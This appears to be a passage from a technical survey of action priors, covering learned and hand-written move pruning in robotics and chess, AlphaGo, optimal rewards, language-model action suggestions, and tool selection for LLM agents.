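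Hand-written rules work less well when there are thousands of actions. *Action Priors for Large Action Spaces in Robotics* (Biza, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated robot arm that builds small structures out of blocks. The arm can pick up or put down a block at any point on a 90 × 90 grid, which gives it 8,100 choices at each step. The researchers trained a neural network on solutions to 15 of 16 building tasks, then used it to narrow down the actions the robot tried while learning the remaining task. They repeated this with each task left out in turn.

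With the learned prior, the robot mastered 14 of the 16 tasks. It mastered three when it explored at random, and four with a hand-written rule to act only where there was an object. The rule kept the robot from grasping at empty space, but the robot often pushed blocks off the work area. A more detailed rule might have done better. The learned prior also needed expert demonstrations for the training tasks, so it still depended on human knowledge.

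### Chess and Go

Early chess programs relied on hand-written *plausible-move generators*. In 1957, Alex Bernstein and his colleagues at IBM wrote a program that used a fixed list of questions, such as whether the king was in check, to select seven moves to consider in each position. It looked four moves ahead, two by each player, and examined about 2,400 lines of play instead of 1.5 million. Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack, which played in human tournaments in 1967, used about 50 rules to choose which moves to consider.

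These generators used hard pruning, and their mistakes compounded. A generator that includes the right move 95% of the time includes it four times in a row only 81% of the time. In 1973, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University stopped selecting moves and rewrote their program to search every legal one. The new program, Chess 4.0, won that year's American computer championship, and most of the strongest programs soon did the same.

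Full-width search still relied on evaluative priors. The programs used *alpha-beta pruning*, which skips a line of play once they have proved that it cannot affect the choice of move. The number of lines skipped depends on the order in which a program tries the moves. With 35 moves per turn, there are about 1.8 billion lines six moves deep, but a program that always tried the best move first would need to examine only about 86,000. Programmers therefore wrote rules for trying promising moves, such as captures, early, and they also wrote the formulas that scored positions. On faster computers, using hand-written rules and formulas to rank moves had worked better than using hand-written rules to discard moves outright.

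In Go, designers switched from specifying the prior to having programs learn it. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's policy network on about 30 million positions to predict strong human players' moves. It then improved a copy through self-play until the copy beat the original in about 80% of games. Yet AlphaGo searched better with the original as its prior. Its developers suggested that human players consider a variety of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on a single one. This fits the finding from simulated curling that the best individual candidates do not always make the best set.

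AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The new program had a better network design, so that match alone does not show that self-play was better than human examples. DeepMind also trained a network of the new design on human games. That network predicted human moves better and was stronger at first, but the self-play program became the stronger player within a day.

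### Sutton's lesson and a reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a general lesson from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later limits them. In his view, search and learning work better in the long run because they improve as computers get faster. Sutton also gave examples from speech recognition and computer vision.

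The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people were still supplying knowledge, but in different places. Image-recognition networks work well partly because their designers built in the assumption that an object looks the same anywhere in the picture. AlphaGo Zero's designers likewise gave it the rules of Go, a network suited to a grid, a search method, and a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing.

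Sutton still wants researchers to build in ways of making discoveries, but not the discoveries people have already made. The assumption about images is hard to classify this way because it is a fact about the world that also makes learning easier.

His lesson is most convincing where an agent can practise millions of times and get an exact score. A cooking robot has no perfect simulator to practise in, and some of its mistakes would hurt people. Even for AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, the designers had to decide that the goal was to win.

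### Giving an agent a different reward

A designer who knows exactly what they want may still do better by rewarding the agent for something else. In 2009, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out what became known as the *optimal reward problem*. The designer has a score U for everything that happens during the agent's life, h, and looks for the reward function R that leads the agent to achieve the highest average score:

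R* = argmax E[U(h) | the agent learns and plans with reward R]

where the maximum is over all the reward functions the designer could use. An ideal agent could do no better than to pursue U itself, but a limited agent sometimes can.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score was the number of steps on which the agent was not hungry. Thirst did not count, but the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers tried many reward functions. The best ones gave a lower reward for being both hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry. Agents with those rewards scored higher than agents rewarded with the designer's score, which gives no immediate sign that drinking is useful.

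A similar problem arises for an agent that cannot look far enough ahead. Suppose a kitchen robot has 12 steps. Peeling a potato takes one step and is worth 1 point to the designer. A casserole takes four steps and is worth 10 points when finished. The robot looks only three steps ahead, so it cannot predict the finished casserole when deciding whether to start one. The table shows what happens if the designer adds a bonus for each of the first three steps of a casserole.

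| Bonus per step | What the robot does | Designer's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Peels 12 potatoes | 12 |
| 2 | Makes three casseroles | 30 |
| 12 | Abandons every casserole before the last step | 0 |

With a bonus of 12, starting a new casserole gives the robot more reward than finishing the old one. The right reward also depends on the robot's abilities. If it could look four steps ahead, it would make the casseroles without any bonus.

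Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis compared changing the reward of such planners with the more usual remedy of adding an estimate of future value at the point where the planner stops looking ahead. They proved that, for many planners, a suitable reward can produce any behaviour that such an estimate can, but not vice versa. However, unlike the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, the new reward may change which policy is best.

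The optimal reward problem gives another reason for Pollock's simple likings. Singh, Lewis and Barto compared the designer's score to evolutionary fitness. An animal cannot work out how each action will affect its number of descendants, so it does better if it is born disliking hunger and pain.

### Language models as advisers

A language model can provide a prior for a new task without an expert's rules or solved examples. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one to suggest actions to a program that learns by trial and error. At each step, the program gives the language model a description of the situation and the allowed actions, then samples five suggestions from the model. A second network, which learns from rewards, estimates the value Q of each suggestion. The program then chooses among them with probabilities proportional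 to e^(Q/α), where α controls how much it explores.

Yan and colleagues prove that as the number of suggestions grows, the program's choices approach those of Ortega and Braun's rule, with the language model as the prior, Q as the utility and 1/α in place of β. With only five suggestions, the program also prunes every action not among them.

One set of tests used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks with up to 50 allowed actions at a time and a reward only at the end. The learning programs trained on recorded attempts at tasks that involved picking something up. The program succeeded in 3% of tasks without the language model and 80% when it chose among the model's suggestions. The language model alone succeeded in 19%. On tasks the program had not trained on, the combination succeeded in 46% and the language model alone in 4%.

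The prior also reduced how much experience the program needed. After learning from 12,000 recorded steps of a cooking game, the ordinary program could chop the ingredients for a salad but not serve it. It succeeded with 24,000 steps, while the program that used a language model's suggestions succeeded with about 1,000.

When Yan and colleagues replaced the original adviser with a larger language model, success on the familiar tasks rose from 73% with five suggestions to 92% with ten, then fell to 73% with fifteen. A longer list is more likely to include the best action, but it also includes more actions whose value the second network has not learned to judge.

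The researchers showed the language model a predetermined list of allowed actions for each game, so it did not have to invent its own.

### Choosing which tools an agent sees

Developers make the same kind of decision when they build agents from language models. They give the model *tools*, which are functions it can call to, for example, search a calendar or send a message, along with a description of each one. Many tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which five services provide 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user asks for anything.

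Long tool lists also lead to mistakes, especially when tools have similar names. In *HumanMCP* (2026), the accuracy of one small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, fell from 98.4% with 10 tools to 88.2% with 100. Two other small models fell by similar amounts. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites a study in which longer lists reduced performance by 7% to 85%. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy declines when a model has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded at once.

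Some of the apparent harm from having more tools may arise because the tasks are harder. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), agents did worse on tasks for which more tools were available, but so did agents that had to use the screen instead of the tools.

One remedy is to compare the user's request with the tools' descriptions and show the model only the closest matches. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with 121 tools. When the system picked a single tool, it was the right one 92.1% of the time, and the amount of tool-description text the model had to read fell by more than 99%. But a user's request may not describe every tool the job will need. In *MCP-Zero* (2025), searches based on the user's words found the right tool 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 90% to 97% when the model wrote its own description of the tool it wanted. The agent in *TheMCPCompany*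 (2025) can search again at every step, so it can look for a tool once it becomes clear that it needs one.

A filter can seem accurate without being selective. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) considers an example with 58 tools, assuming that four suit the task. If a filter showed the model 29 tools chosen at random, at least one of the four would be included about 94% of the time. A 94% success rate would therefore be no better than chance for a filter that keeps half the tools.

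AI companies now offer *tool search*, which lets a model look up tools when it needs them. In Anthropic's example, it cuts the tokens used before work begins from about 77,000 to 8,700. In the company's tests with large sets of tools, it raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. OpenAI tested its own version on 250 tasks with 36 MCP servers, the programs that supply the tools. According to VentureBeat, it reduced token use by 47% but did not improve accuracy. The two companies used different models and tests, so their results do not show when tool search improves accuracy and when it only reduces token use.

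Developers still shape what the model considers by deciding which tools exist and writing the names and descriptions that the search depends on. Anthropic advises them to keep the three to five most-used tools always loaded, which gives those tools an advantage over the rest. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* describes a list of allowed tools that a developer can set, and OpenAI also lets developers run the search in their own software.

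Restricting the list can prevent harm as well as save effort. If a recipe assistant has no payment tool, and no other tool that can make payments, it cannot spend the user's money, even if it reads instructions to do so on a misleading web page. A learned prior that makes payments very unlikely does not guarantee this. An assistant that can run any program might still find a way to pay without a payment tool.

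### Comparing the sources

| Source of the prior | Cost | Coverage | Adaptability | Ease of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | An expert's time | Situations the expert foresaw | Someone has to rewrite them | High |
| A specially chosen reward | Many trials to find a good one | Every situation the reward can score | May need changing when the agent improves | The reward is easy to read, but its effects are hard to predict |
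| Solved practice tasks | Solving the tasks, and often choosing features | Tasks that resemble the practice | Needs new examples | High for a few weighted features, low for a large network |
| Self-play | Millions of games and an accurate simulator | Potentially the whole game | Improves with further play | Low |
| A pretrained language model | Huge to train, but cheap to reuse | Very broad but uneven | Changes with instructions or further training | The suggestions are readable, but their causes are not |

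Hand-written rules are the easiest to inspect, but reading a rule does not show whether it prunes something useful. Early chess programmers could read every line of their move generators but could not prevent them from leaving out good moves. A learned prior may be easy to test even if it is impossible to read. A developer can solve small problems completely and count how often the prior would have pruned the best action. If the small problems resemble the large ones, this test could reveal a fault like that of the Minecraft agent, which sometimes could not dig when it needed to. The developer could then lower the pruning threshold or let the planner occasionally try a pruned action.
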